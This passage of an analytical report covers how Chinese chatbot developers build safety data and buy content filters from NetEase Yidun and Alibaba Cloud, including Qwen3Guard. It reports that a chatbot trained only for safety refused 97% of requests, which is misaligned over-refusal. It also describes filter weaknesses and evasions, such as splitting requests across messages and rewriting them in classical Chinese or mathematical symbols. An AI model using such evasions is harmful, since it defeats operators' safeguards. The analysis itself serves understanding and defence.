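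If a spot check finds any illegal content in functional data, the company must discard the whole batch, but it can keep a batch of safety data if no more than 5% of the examples fail. The rules presumably differ because reviewers read every safety example and can correct the bad ones individually. They only sample functional data, so one illegal item suggests that there are others they have not seen.

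Safety data also contains forbidden questions and deliberately bad answers, which is a good reason to store it separately. If someone mixed the bad answers into the ordinary training data, the model could learn to imitate them. Even so, assessors treat separate storage as optional.

These rules prepare annotators for the 31 risks in the general standard, which do not explicitly include biological weapons or loss of control over AI. An annotator needs scientific training to judge whether a technical answer would help someone make a pathogen more contagious, but the exam does not have to test for that training.

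### How much is known about the workforce

The number of people who write or label safety data for Chinese chatbots is unknown, and their pay is unclear. Companies only have to employ enough annotators for the amount of work.

By a rough estimate, a small team could meet the minimum. If each answer takes five minutes to write, ten annotators could write 6,200 in about seven working days, plus time for review. A large developer will need far more examples, in several languages and formats, and will have to keep updating them.

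Figures for the wider data annotation industry are not much help. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published *数据标注产业发展研究报告* (2025), a report on data annotation written with an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. The report defines the industry broadly, to include selecting, cleaning, classifying and checking data of any kind, so a headcount on that basis would include people who outline cars in photographs. The government has promoted the industry since December 2024, when the National Data Administration issued a policy to develop it.

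The 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship work are also a poor guide. Nearly all of them appeared before ChatGPT, and most came from social media and news companies hiring people to review posts. Batke and Edelson report that the study that counted the advertisements found no significant effect of advances in text and image analysis on recruitment. Automation had not replaced human reviewers by then, but the study could not measure the effect of today's language models.

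Reviewing posts is also much faster work than writing safety data. At 10,000 items a day, a front-line reviewer has about three seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. Second-line reviewers, who monitor the first group's work, check around 50,000 a day, or nearly two a second, according to a search-engine employee cited by Batke and Edelson. Nobody can read most posts properly at that speed. A second review of safety data would be of little use if companies ran it that fast. The annotation standard does not limit how many examples one person may review in a day.

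The standard treats working conditions mainly as a matter of data security. Annotators who work together at one site must have a separate area with controlled access, while those who work elsewhere need secure devices and connections. The software logs what they do, and the company must cut off their access when they leave. The standard has no rules on pay, working hours or psychological support for people who spend their days looking at violent or pornographic material.

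### How machines share the work

Content-security vendors already use models for much of the labelling. DataFunSummit's *Data‑Centric AI Practices for Content Moderation at NetEase Yidun*, an undated summary of a talk, describes a process in which staff first define the categories and refine the written guidelines, then a model adds provisional labels and people label only selected items. This saves a lot of time because forbidden content is rare. If one post in 10,000 broke a rule, an annotator reading posts at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one example. But if the model helps choose what people see, they may not see a new kind of violation that it fails to recognise.

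NetEase Yidun also handles unclear boundaries between categories, partly with models that sort content in stages and partly by retrieving similar examples for comparison. These methods are for moderating online content in general, so they are better evidence of how companies label posts and images than of how they write a chatbot's answers.

Chinese state television reported in early 2025 that machines did about 60% of all data labelling, according to China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025). The labelling of safety data for chatbots is presumably not fully automated, since the general standard still requires a person to approve every example.

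The same China Media Project article examines a leaked dataset in which a language model does an annotator's job. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found the data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. The files totalled 300 gigabytes and contained 133,000 items, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Each article came with a prompt instructing the model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and sort it into one of 38 categories. Most of the articles were from 2024, and they ranged from official announcements to sensational posts on personal accounts.

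The highest-priority categories were military affairs, social developments and current affairs. Taiwan's political situation was the only specific example in the 38 descriptions. When the researchers gave the prompt and an article to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, it returned one of the categories in a format that other software could read.

This dataset was not necessarily made for a censorship model, though many people have described it that way. The model sorted articles by subject, regardless of whether they were accurate or acceptable to officials. The military material included a friendly story about Indian and Chinese soldiers that fitted the official line, and an article about North Korea that later disappeared from the internet. The labels would help someone monitor public opinion, and perhaps choose posts to delete, but they do not show that anyone deleted a post or trained a new model,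 or how a chatbot learns to answer political questions.

The data's owner is also unknown. China Media Project could not confirm that the data came from Baidu, although parts of its article treat the company as the owner. Baidu rents out servers, so the data could belong to a customer. The purpose stated in the prompt is "public opinion monitoring services", an industry that sells to companies as well as to local governments.

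### Where data and staff are lacking

Law (2026) argues in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that repression makes censorship harder to automate. People who fear punishment censor themselves or use coded language, which leaves fewer clear examples of dissent for annotators to label. Foreign social media posts can fill only part of the gap, because people inside China use different slang and allusions. Foreign annotators often miss these references. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, sees the difficulty of automating censorship as a reason for hope.

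However, companies have learned to detect some of these tricks. In 2015, posts that used homophones, words that sound like a forbidden term, stayed online three times longer than similar posts. By 2021, Baidu and Tencent were checking for homophones, according to Batke and Edelson. The shortage also matters less for chatbots than for social media. A chatbot company does not have to wait for users to write something forbidden, because annotators can write the questions themselves, though they still need to know which new phrases and allusions to include.

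The gap is clearer in minority languages. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) examines a law that took effect in mid-2026. Its provisions include a requirement that schools teach mainly in Mandarin and a duty to delete and report content that undermines ethnic unity. Lopez found that the models tested would still write hate speech on request in Kazakh and Mongolian, even though platforms have had to police incitement to ethnic hatred since 2020. The most likely explanation is a lack of safety examples in those languages, but a weak outer filter could have contributed.

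Other evidence points to a shortage of data. According to a news report republished by Turkistan Times, minority languages are a long-standing blind spot for state surveillance, and DeepSeek and other commercial models have limited ability in them. The report covers *The Party's AI* (2025), a study by the Australian think tank ASPI. China has about 12 million Uyghurs, 6 million Tibetans and 6 million Mongolians, so there is much less text in their languages to train on than in Chinese.

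The state is trying to build up this data. Researchers at Tibet University trained a Tibetan model, SunshineGLM, on about 28.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), including news, legal texts and dictionary entries, according to Tibetan Review. But Lopez and Ottinger conclude that the state's progress is not reaching the commercial models that people use. General text also does more to help a model understand Tibetan than to teach it which answers to refuse. To teach it that, a company needs annotators who know both the language and the rules.

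The annotation standard does little to make companies hire annotators who work in languages other than Chinese. It recommends at least 200 examples for each risk but sets no minimum for each language, so a company can meet the recommendation entirely in Chinese. A company that wants safety data in Kazakh needs at least two qualified Kazakh speakers, because the person who writes an answer cannot also review it.

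## NetEase Yidun and the market for outside content filtering

Developers that do not want to build their own content filters can rent them, and one of the main sellers is NetEase Yidun (网易易盾). Yidun belongs to the business-services arm of NetEase, an internet company best known for games, email and news. Its software scans text, images, audio and video for forbidden material. NetEase Smart Enterprise Tech+'s *How NetEase Optimizes AI for Digital Content Risk Control and Cost Efficiency*, a summary of a November 2022 talk by the Yidun engineer Li Yuke, lists both NetEase's own services and many outside companies as users.

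NetEase moderated its own services before selling moderation to other companies. In July 2026 the technology news site ITBear credited Yidun with more than 20 years in content security, presumably counting those early years. ITBear also called Yidun a core drafter of the national safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and a NetEase subsidiary did help write it. Yidun therefore knows the rules well, but it also has a commercial interest in strict rules.

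### What Yidun sells to AI developers

Yidun used to concentrate on detecting forbidden content. By June 2026, according to ITBear, it was offering chatbot developers help from training through launch and daily operation. Its slogan for this is "built-in safety plus outer fence". Built-in safety means work on the model itself, such as removing forbidden material from the training data. The outer fence is a set of checks around the finished model.

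These checks cover the sources a chatbot retrieves as well as what users type. For example, a user may ask a harmless question about a famous square, and the chatbot may search the web and find a banned account of what happened there. A filter that checked only the question would miss this. Further checks cover the answer, and people review cases the software cannot settle. Yidun also advises customers on the official tests and recommends larger question banks and a higher refusal rate than the national minimums.

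NetEase announced a new product range at the World Internet Conference on 3 November 2026. 界面's *网易智企首发易盾双向架构AI原生安全产品体系* (2026), a short news item, describes the range's three layers: content and data, interaction and identity, and models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). The first products include an AI agent that reviews content, a faked-face detector called DeepGuard, and protection for AI applications and agents.

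Confirmed names of chatbot developers that use Yidun are hard to find. ITBear's *AI时代内容安全如何保障？* (2026), a comparison of six vendors, mentions Yidun customers in finance, media and education but names only one, a bank.

### From cheap checks to expensive ones

Checking everything with the best available model would be slow and expensive, so Yidun uses a funnel, in which cheap checks deal with most items and pass on the rest. NetEase has described the parts in separate talks and articles, mostly about moderating online content in general, and a chatbot developer may get a different combination. A full funnel has five stages:

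1. **Fixed rules.** Keyword lists catch exact matches at almost no cost, but miss anything phrased differently.
2. **A small classifier.** In Li's 2022 system, a lightweight neural network recognised 70–80% of inputs as normal, and these went no further.
3. **Specialised models.** A second network marked suspicious regions in the remaining images, and more precise models examined each region. Separate services read any text in the picture, recognised faces and looked for weapons. The system used more layers of the network and a higher resolution for difficult images.
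4. **A large model.** Yidun launched one for content moderation in July 2024, according to the technology news site 钛媒体. It was meant for harder cases, such as illegal advertisements whose authors were trying to avoid detection.
5. **People.** Reviewers decide the doubtful cases, and engineers can use their decisions to improve the earlier stages.

Running the small classifier first can save a lot of compute. Suppose it uses 1 unit per image and the later models use 20. If the classifier clears 75% of the images, the average is 1 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 units per image, compared with 20 if the later models ran on everything.

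Later stages cannot catch a violation that the classifier has wrongly cleared, because they never receive the image. If each of three stages wrongly clears 2% of the violations that reach it, the funnel catches only about 94% of all violations (0.98³). Engineers can make the first stage stricter, but it will then send more harmless images to later stages, which raises the cost.

The order of the stages can also vary. NetEase Smart Enterprise Tech+'s *How to Strengthen AIGC Content Safety with Multimodal Data and Model Upgrades*, an undated summary of a company article, describes using a language model near the front of the funnel to sort incoming content and route it for further checks. NetEase reports that this lowers costs and shortens development, but gives no figures.

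Human reviewers can only read a chatbot conversation afterwards, so the software has to block or allow a doubtful answer without them. A social network can hold a doubtful post until a reviewer has looked at it, but chatbot users expect an answer almost immediately. Alibaba Cloud's *Solution for stream-based content moderation of large model outputs*, for example, offers checks that take under 100 milliseconds for each segment of an answer.

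ITBear's July article reports that one unnamed social platform needed people to review only 10% of doubtful items and reached an overall accuracy of 99.99%. The accuracy figure alone is weak evidence that the filter works well, because a filter that approves everything would also be 99.99% accurate if one post in 10,000 broke the rules. A buyer would learn more from recall, the share of violations that the filter catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are violations.

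### Rare and disguised violations

Violations are rare, and many look much like harmless material or take up only a tiny part of a picture, according to a summary of a Yidun talk on besthub.dev. New kinds keep appearing, so a classifier that worked last year may miss new slang or symbols.

Few-shot tuning is one way to teach a filter to catch a new kind of violation from a small set of examples. Engineers take a large model already trained on huge amounts of ordinary text and images, then train it further on those examples. The model already recognises faces, flags and written characters, so it only has to learn the new distinction and needs far fewer examples than a classifier trained from scratch.

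Engineers can generate training examples when even a few are hard to find. NetEase used image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make training pictures for recognising people in stylised images, which could include a political leader drawn as a cartoon character. NetEase reports that recall and precision both rose from 30% to over 90%, and that labelling fell by more than 60%.

Yidun can also store labelled examples and compare each new image with them, so staff can add a new symbol without retraining the whole model. In one NetEase project, the method had a recall of 97% and a precision of 87.6%, so about one in eight flags was a mistake.

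Analyzing text and images together catches violations that neither contains on its own. For example, someone might post a photograph of a candle on 4 June with the words "the same date, every year". Each is harmless alone, but together they commemorate the Tiananmen Square massacre. Separate text and image filters could approve the post, while a model that examines the picture, words and date together can learn what the combination means. NetEase also combines signals to identify people, using posture, clothing and background as well as faces, which it says raised recall by 10% at a precision of 98%.

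In NetEase Smart Enterprise Tech+'s *Boosting AI Efficiency in Digital Content Risk Control*, an interview from the 2022 conference, Li said that combined analysis could improve performance but was more expensive, so it mattered when it was introduced.

All these results come from NetEase, which also chose the test cases. In the July 2024 announcement, for instance, NetEase claimed that recall had improved by more than 30% on "some" difficult pornographic samples, but did not give the starting figure. Outside researchers have compared some of Yidun's competitors. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), a study of how well software detects abusive new Chinese slang, tested seven language models and moderation services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, but did not test Yidun.

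### The other sellers

Several kinds of company compete for this work:

| Type of seller | Examples | What they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Content-security specialists | NetEase Yidun, Shumei | Filtering for many media and industries; Shumei also looks for suspicious accounts and devices |
| Cloud companies | Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei | Filtering alongside the computing services a customer already rents |
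| Cybersecurity firms | Knownsec, Qi'anxin, Topsec, Venustech, Sangfor, DBAPPSecurity | Protection of models against attack; Knownsec also filters content |
| Testing companies | 布兰矩阵 | Simulated attacks on models and their filters, with a written report |

ITBear's comparison ranks Yidun first for complex content, but the ranking is weak evidence of quality because it uses no common test and nearly all its performance figures come from unnamed customers. Baidu's service supposedly blocked over 95% of attempts to trick one customer-service chatbot, while Shumei's raised the share of violations stopped on a livestreaming platform to 98.5%. The two figures measure different tasks, so they cannot show which filter is better. ITBear sensibly advises buyers to try several products on samples from their own business.

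Cybersecurity firms also entered the market, with products that mainly stop prompt injection, in which malicious instructions make a model ignore its rules. Some also deal with corrupted training data. According to a June 2026 promotional article on 中华网, more than ten Chinese vendors launched security products for large models in 2025 and 2026. The article also describes a separate kind of product that controls how a company's employees use AI, for example by stopping them from pasting confidential documents into a chatbot.

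Most of these services charge by use. Alibaba Cloud lists a price of $0.60 per 1,000 calls for text moderation with a language model, and customers who make no calls pay nothing. Testing can also be billed by use. The terms of service of the Shanghai company 布兰矩阵, *Orbital Supervision 模型安全评测平台 用户使用协议（企业版）* (2026), cover usage billing, attack tests and downloadable PDF safety reports.

iResearch, a Chinese market research company, estimated in June 2026 that Yidun had about 43.7% of the market for large-model content risk control. It forecast that the market would grow by more than 30% a year, which would more than double its size in three years. This seems plausible, since the number of officially filed AI services roughly quadrupled between the end of 2024 and October 2026. Not every new service will need a new filtering contract, though, because some developers build their own filters.

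The 43.7% is harder to interpret because it is unclear how iResearch defined the market. If it counted only sales by outside vendors, it left out filtering that large developers do themselves, and Yidun's share of all chatbot filtering in China would be smaller. The share also depends on how iResearch counted cloud companies, which can sell filtering as part of a larger package. It is also unclear whether NetEase paid for the research or supplied data. The estimate suggests that Yidun is a major seller, but is weak evidence of how many Chinese chatbots depend on it.

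### Why a developer would buy a filter

A company that can train a chatbot can usually train a classifier too. It could also use the chatbot to judge its own answers, but running a large model a second time for every answer takes time and computing power. A small specialised model is faster and cheaper to run, and a vendor has already built one.

Keeping the filter up to date is probably a stronger reason to buy. A developer working alone learns what to block from official guidance, complaints and its own mistakes, while a vendor can combine lessons from many customers. If officials object to a new nickname for a leader on one platform, the vendor can block it for all its customers. Yidun claimed in 2024 that its large model had cut response times for new risks to hours. A developer with a small compliance team would struggle to match that, especially at night or during a political crisis.

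An outside filter also provides a second check on a model's answers. NetEase argues that developers should combine safety training with third-party detection. NetEase profits from this advice, but it makes sense technically. Under the national standard, a model can pass the main test with forbidden content in 10% of its answers. If an outside filter catches 90% of those, users will see forbidden content in 1% of all answers. The filter will catch fewer if it shares the model's weaknesses, for example if neither recognises a new coded phrase.

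Vendors can also help with paperwork, because their logs and test reports can provide some of the evidence that officials ask for. The company offering the chatbot remains legally responsible for its answers, even if it bought the filter from someone else.

Whether buying is cheaper depends on the number of users. At Alibaba Cloud's list price, checking each question and each answer once would cost about $44,000 a year for a chatbot with 100,000 exchanges a day, and about $4.4 million for one with 10 million. Checking long answers in segments would cost more. Large customers can presumably negotiate a discount, but at that size a developer could also pay for a team of its own.

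Privacy is another reason for a developer to build its own filter, because a vendor's cloud filter normally receives users' conversations, which may contain medical details or trade secrets. Some vendors will install their software on the customer's own servers, but this costs more. A developer can also use its own filter for ordinary conversations and a vendor for images, audio or difficult cases.

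### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

The risks Yidun describes in public are mostly familiar from content moderation, such as pornography, illegal advertising, misinformation, fraud, faked faces and harm to minors. Weapons appear in Li's 2022 talk, but only as objects the system detects in images. Recognising a rifle in a photograph has little in common with judging whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a nerve agent. None of the talks, articles and product announcements described above includes a category for loss of control over AI or for help with cyberattacks, though customers may receive a longer list of labels.

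The "models and agents" layer in the November 2026 range sounds closer to catastrophic risk, but the announcement does not specify which dangers it covers. Elsewhere in this market, such products mostly protect AI systems from outsiders. 布兰矩阵, for example, scans the add-on "skills" that agents can load. This could prevent a criminal from taking over a company's agent, but it might not detect an agent that acted against its operator without outside interference.

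Yidun could still help spread protection against catastrophic misuse quickly. If it built a reliable filter for questions about biological weapons, many customers could add it to the checks they already use. But the 31 risks in the national standard give customers little reason to ask for such a filter, and Yidun would need biologists to write the labelling rules and check the results.

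## Alibaba Cloud as both model developer and moderation seller

Alibaba develops Qwen, a leading family of Chinese AI models, and its cloud division sells content filters to companies that use Qwen or compete with it. The cloud division publishes its technical documentation, which describes what customers get in more detail than is available for most vendors.

Alibaba Cloud has two overlapping product lines, Content Moderation and AI Guardrails. Its *AI Guardrails product overview* recommends Content Moderation for platforms where users post material, and Guardrails for chatbots and other generative AI. Customers can use Guardrails with models from OpenAI, Anthropic or open-source developers, and to clean training data. Content Moderation also includes a service that uses a language model to check AI-generated text.

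### What the filter returns

A customer's software sends the text service up to 2,000 characters at a time. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Text Moderation with LLMs*, the service returns one or more risk labels, such as "suspected gambling-related content", usually with a confidence score from 0 to 100. It also returns an overall risk level of high, medium, low or none, based on score thresholds the customer sets. The customer needs to test these thresholds on its own material, because a score of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the text breaks a rule.

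Customers can switch labels on and off and add their own lists of forbidden words. Changes take effect in two to five minutes, and any match with a customer's own list counts as high risk. But customers of Model Studio, the platform where Alibaba Cloud rents out models, cannot switch off certain "red-line" labels, according to the company's guide for them.

Some rules are too complicated for a word list. For example, a broker might want to stop its chatbot from promising investment returns, but there are many ways to word such a promise. Alibaba Cloud's *Moderation Agent* lets the broker describe the rule in ordinary language and choose a Qwen model to apply it.

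### One request from start to finish

In this invented example, a museum runs a chatbot on another developer's model and buys Guardrails. A visitor asks which national leaders came to the museum in the 1980s and why one of them lost his job.

1. The museum's software sends the question to Guardrails before the model receives it.
2. Guardrails returns the label "political figure" with a score of 62, which is medium risk under the museum's settings.
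3. Alibaba Cloud's *API integration guide* recommends blocking high-risk content, sending medium-risk content to a human reviewer and usually letting low-risk content through. But the visitor is waiting, so the museum has set its software to let medium-risk questions through and rely on the next check.
4. The model writes an answer that describes how the Party removed the leader. The software sends the answer to Guardrails before showing it.
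5. Guardrails returns the label "sensitive political content" with a score of 93, which is high risk.
6. The software discards the answer and shows a fixed message. Alibaba Cloud uses "Sorry, I cannot answer your question" in its own sample settings.

Guardrails only reports the risk, and the museum's software determines the response. Model Studio blocks content itself. In Alibaba Cloud's example, a user asks for a plan to rob a bank and gets an error message instead of an answer. The message refers to inappropriate output, which suggests that the filter let the question through and blocked the answer. The platform's models also have their own compliance check, which Alibaba Cloud describes as usually effective, so the paid filter is an extra layer.

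Many companies connect to the filter through a gateway, software that sits between an application and its models. The gateway's default settings can matter as much as the filter. One such connection, documented in Apache APISIX's *ai aliyun content moderation*, checks only the user's newest message by default. A user might therefore get a forbidden request past the filter by splitting it across several messages. Another gateway, described in API7's *Alibaba Cloud AI Guardrails*, blocks the conversation by default if the filter fails or takes too long. This is safer, but an outage at Alibaba Cloud could then stop chatbots that run on other companies' models from working.

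### What it costs

These are list prices for 10,000 calls:

| Text service | Market | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Basic check of AI-generated text | Mainland China | 7.5 yuan |
| Check of a language model's answers, in fragments | Mainland China | 15 yuan |
| Check of AI-generated text by a language model | Mainland China | 20 yuan |
| Moderation Agent, with the customer's own rules | Mainland China | 20–100 yuan |
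| Moderation Agent, with the customer's own rules | Singapore | 50–250 yuan |
| Standard Guardrails check | International | $6 |
| Guardrails check with Qwen3Guard | International | $8 |

The 20-yuan service costs about $2.80, less than half the standard international price. The price range for Moderation Agent depends on the Qwen model the customer chooses, and long custom rules cost more. Alibaba Cloud's *Pricing for detection Agent* gives the same range for custom rules in Guardrails.

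Alibaba Cloud's Guardrails checks for forbidden content by default, and customers can add checks for prompt injection and leaked personal data. Each check costs $6 per 10,000 questions or answers, according to the international price list from March 2026, *Activation and billing overview*. Checking 10,000 questions and their answers would therefore cost $12 for forbidden content alone and $36 for all three checks.

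Checking answers while the model is still writing them takes many more moderation calls. Alibaba Cloud's *Text moderation for streaming output from a language model* calculates the cost for a service that produces ten answers a second, each about 1,000 tokens long. The model, an older version of Qwen, costs about 207,000 yuan a month. Checking every 200 tokens adds 97,200 yuan, or 47%, and checking every 500 tokens adds 38,800 yuan. Longer gaps between checks let users see more of a bad answer before the filter can stop it.

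A fixed monthly fee is much cheaper at this size. The customer pays 16,700 yuan, or 8% of the model's cost, for 500 checks a second. Alibaba Cloud says this allows one check for every 5 to 10 tokens, but the service in its example produces 10,000 tokens a second, which works out to one check for every 20 tokens.

### Qwen3Guard

Qwen3Guard is the guard model behind some of these services. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released it with open weights in September 2025. It comes in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and supports 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud recommends filters based on it to its Model Studio customers.

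Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, list eight categories for both questions and answers:

- violence, including how to make or obtain weapons
- non-violent crime, such as hacking and drug production
- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts, including discrimination and harassment
- politically sensitive topics
- copyright violation

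A ninth category, for questions only, covers jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules.

Most guard models sort text into safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context, such as a sex scene that might suit a novelist but not a children's tutor. A customer can treat these cases as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The team had few examples of controversial text, so it used disagreement between models to find more. It split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient model on each half. Each pair then classified the other half, and the team labelled a text controversial if the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks texts that divided Alibaba's models, which may not be the texts that people in different countries would disagree about.

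One version of Qwen3Guard reads complete texts, and another, called Stream, judges each token as the chatbot produces it. Stream raises an alarm when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. To train it, the team found the token at which each bad answer became unsafe. They cut the answer off after each token and had several models finish it many times. They marked a token as the point where the answer became unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations from there were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe.

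In about 86% of 813 test answers, Stream raised its first alarm in the same sentence that human annotators had chosen. Detecting unsafe text from reasoning models was harder because they write long, messy notes before they answer. With those notes included, Stream detected the problem within 128 tokens, or roughly a paragraph, in about 67% of cases, so a user who can see the notes may read a good deal of unsafe text first. Stream scored about two points lower on average than the version that reads complete texts.

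**Benchmark results.** The team measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), with 100 as the maximum. These averages, calculated from the individual results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, compare the largest Qwen3Guard with the best of seven other guard models:

| Test | Strict mode | Loose mode | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
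| English questions, seven datasets | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| English answers, seven datasets | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 |
| Chinese questions, two general datasets | 78.0 | 81.8 | 78.5 |
| Chinese answers, three general datasets | 84.3 | 85.2 | 76.1 |
| Chinese political questions | 88.6 | 72.3 | 48.3 |
| Chinese political answers | 90.4 | 85.3 | 46.5 |

The report's higher average of 90.0 for English questions uses the better mode's score on each dataset, while most competing models had only one mode. A customer that used a single mode throughout would get about 86, slightly below the best competitor. Qwen3Guard's lead on answers is more convincing because it holds in both modes.

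Its largest lead by far is on Chinese politics. The other models' developers had little reason to teach them what Chinese officials consider sensitive. The dataset, which contains 1,412 questions and 4,038 answers, is Alibaba's own, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the labels are reasonable.

A developer can also use Qwen3Guard to train a chatbot, by rewarding answers that the guard classifies as safe. The Qwen team tried this on a small Qwen model. When the team rewarded only safety, an independent guard model classified every answer as safe, but the chatbot refused 97% of the test requests. Adding a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusals cut the refusal rate to 5%, and 98% of answers were still classified as safe. About nine-tenths of the test requests were harmful, so the chatbot had learned to give harmless answers to requests it would otherwise have refused. This would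 help a company that must meet the national standard's limits on both forbidden answers and refusals.

### Newer guard models

In January 2026, another Alibaba team, Alibaba-AAIG, published *YuFeng-XGuard*, a guard model built on Qwen3 with 28 risk categories. It gives a verdict in its first token and can then explain its reasons, so a live service can use the verdict and leave the explanation for later review. An operator can add or change a category through written instructions, without retraining the model. The team reports a higher average F1 score than Qwen3Guard and other models.

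The Qwen team does not appear to have released a public replacement for Qwen3Guard. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark from August, and *PGuard* (2026), a November paper on a newer guard model, both still use Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard for comparison. Alibaba Cloud has adopted newer models faster in its paid services, and Moderation Agent customers can choose general-purpose models up to Qwen3.8.

### Politics and weapons

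Alibaba's open guard models and its mainland cloud service treat politics very differently:

| Subject | Qwen3Guard | YuFeng-XGuard | Cloud labels, mainland | Cloud labels, international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | One category, for demonstrably false claims | No separate category; covers riots, illegal assemblies and extremism | 23 labels | Three labels, one for sensitive content about mainland China |
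| Religion | No separate category | No separate category | Five labels, one for each of five religions | One label, for blasphemy |
| Conventional weapons | Part of violence | One category | One label | One label |
| CBRN | No separate category | No separate category | No separate label | No separate label |
| Cyberattacks | Part of non-violent crime | Several categories | No separate label | No separate label |
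| Loss of control over AI | None | None | None | None |

The 23 political labels make up more than a quarter of the mainland list. Some distinguish the current national leader from past ones, and relatives the state has disclosed from those it has not. Others cover separatism, "ideological violations" and disputes in which citizens defend their rights. The list covers several services, so a chatbot developer may receive fewer labels.

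Many of these labels would apply to true statements. Qwen3Guard's political category is much narrower on paper, covering only deliberate falsehoods that could deceive the public or cause social harm. Its high score on Alibaba's political dataset suggests that the model may not follow that definition in practice. If the dataset contains true but forbidden statements, the model has learned a broader rule. But foreign guard models would also do badly if the dataset contained only false claims about Chinese history they had never learned to recognise.

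The filters may still flag some requests about weapons of mass destruction, even though they have no CBRN category. Qwen3Guard would probably flag a request for a nerve agent as violence, and YuFeng-XGuard has a category for unethical science that includes irresponsible genetic engineering. But without a separate category, a customer cannot set a stricter threshold for biological weapons than for hunting rifles, or easily measure how well the filter detects requests about biological weapons.

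A customer could write its own rule, such as flagging answers that would help someone make a virus more contagious, but the rule would not give a model the expert knowledge to apply it. These categories describe products for customers, so they are not evidence of how Alibaba tests its own models for catastrophic risks.

### Why most alarms are false

At least half of the examples in Alibaba's political dataset are harmful. Harmful content is much rarer in real conversations, so a filter can score well on a benchmark even if most of the messages it flags in actual use are harmless.

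Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers and 0.1% of them are prohibited. Suppose also that a filter catches 95% of the prohibited answers and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of Alibaba's filters.

- Prohibited answers: 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000
- Correct alarms: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500
- False alarms: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900
- All alarms: 9,500 + 99,900 = 109,400
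- Share of alarms that are correct: 9,500 ÷ 109,400 ≈ 9%

The same filter would have an F1 score of about 97 on a test in which half the answers were prohibited. Even if it caught every prohibited answer, the share of correct alarms would still be about 9%. Reducing the rate of wrongly flagged answers from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

If the software blocks every answer the filter flags, users lose more than ten harmless answers for every prohibited one it stops. Having people review the flagged answers instead, at one minute each, would take about 1,800 hours.

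A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose a larger model reads only the flagged answers and recognises 95% of the prohibited ones. The result then depends on how many false alarms it clears:

| Result | One check | Second check clears 80% of false alarms | Second check clears 95% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining alarms | 109,400 | 29,005 | 14,020 |
| False alarms | 99,900 | 19,980 | 4,995 |
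| Share of alarms that are correct | 9% | 31% | 64% |
| Prohibited answers missed | 500 | 975 | 975 |

The second check adds little to the cost. At Alibaba Cloud's mainland prices, the first check would cost 20,000 yuan for 10 million short answers, and a second check with the most expensive Moderation Agent would add about 1,100 yuan. Running that agent on every answer would cost 100,000 yuan.

But the second check nearly doubles the number of prohibited answers that reach users. A company that fears the regulator more than annoying its customers may prefer to block every flagged answer. Or it could block answers with very high scores immediately and use the second check only for doubtful ones.

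### Labelling AI-generated content

Alibaba Cloud also sells tools for meeting a separate duty to tell people when content comes from AI. The Administrative Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content set out the rules, and GB 45438-2025 sets out the technical methods. Unlike the standards for model safety and annotation, GB 45438-2025 is mandatory.

Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes a system that detects AI-generated content, adds digital watermarks and verifies compliance. Alibaba uses it in Qwen and other products. A social network can also use it to check pictures that people made with another company's AI. The network sends a picture to Alibaba Cloud, which looks for an implicit identifier, a hidden mark that identifies the picture as AI-generated. If it finds one, it returns the information stored with the mark, and the network can add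 a visible label.

A screenshot or careful editing may remove the hidden mark. The service must then analyze the picture itself, and can only report that AI probably made it. More advanced versions check for faked faces and for photographs that AI has partly altered. The video service can also read hidden marks, but the text and voice services only estimate whether AI produced the content, so they could label something a person wrote as "AI-generated".

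TC260 has recognised the system as an example of how to apply the standard. The recognition is good evidence that the system fits the rules, but not that its detectors are accurate.

### Selling to competitors

A chatbot company that uses Alibaba Cloud's filter sends its users' questions and its model's answers to a competing model developer. Alibaba could learn from them what customers want and where the model fails. There is no evidence that it has done so, and a large cloud company would risk losing many customers if it did.

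A customer can get more privacy by paying for separate computing resources, but the models there do not receive the updates that other customers get, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Overview of billing for dedicated instances*. The customer would then have an older filter, which is a serious drawback when forbidden topics can change overnight. Foreign customers also have to consider where their data goes. Alibaba Cloud's *Content Moderation* says that the large-model version of the Frankfurt service sends data to Singapore.

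A competitor can avoid this by running Qwen3Guard on its own servers, since the weights are open. The competitor would still need to add its own political rules, because the Qwen team warns that the model may not reflect local laws and sensitivities.

Other filter sellers also build on Alibaba's models. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor built on a small Qwen3 model, trained on about 200,000 examples, and put into service in March 2026. Between April and June, some users got past it by rewriting their requests in classical Chinese or hiding them in mathematical symbols. Sangfor used these cases to train new versions.

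If a chatbot, its filter and the model that reviews the filter's alarms are all Qwen models, their shared foundation could make the second check less useful. A company that wants an independent one would do better to choose a model from another developer, even if it costs more.

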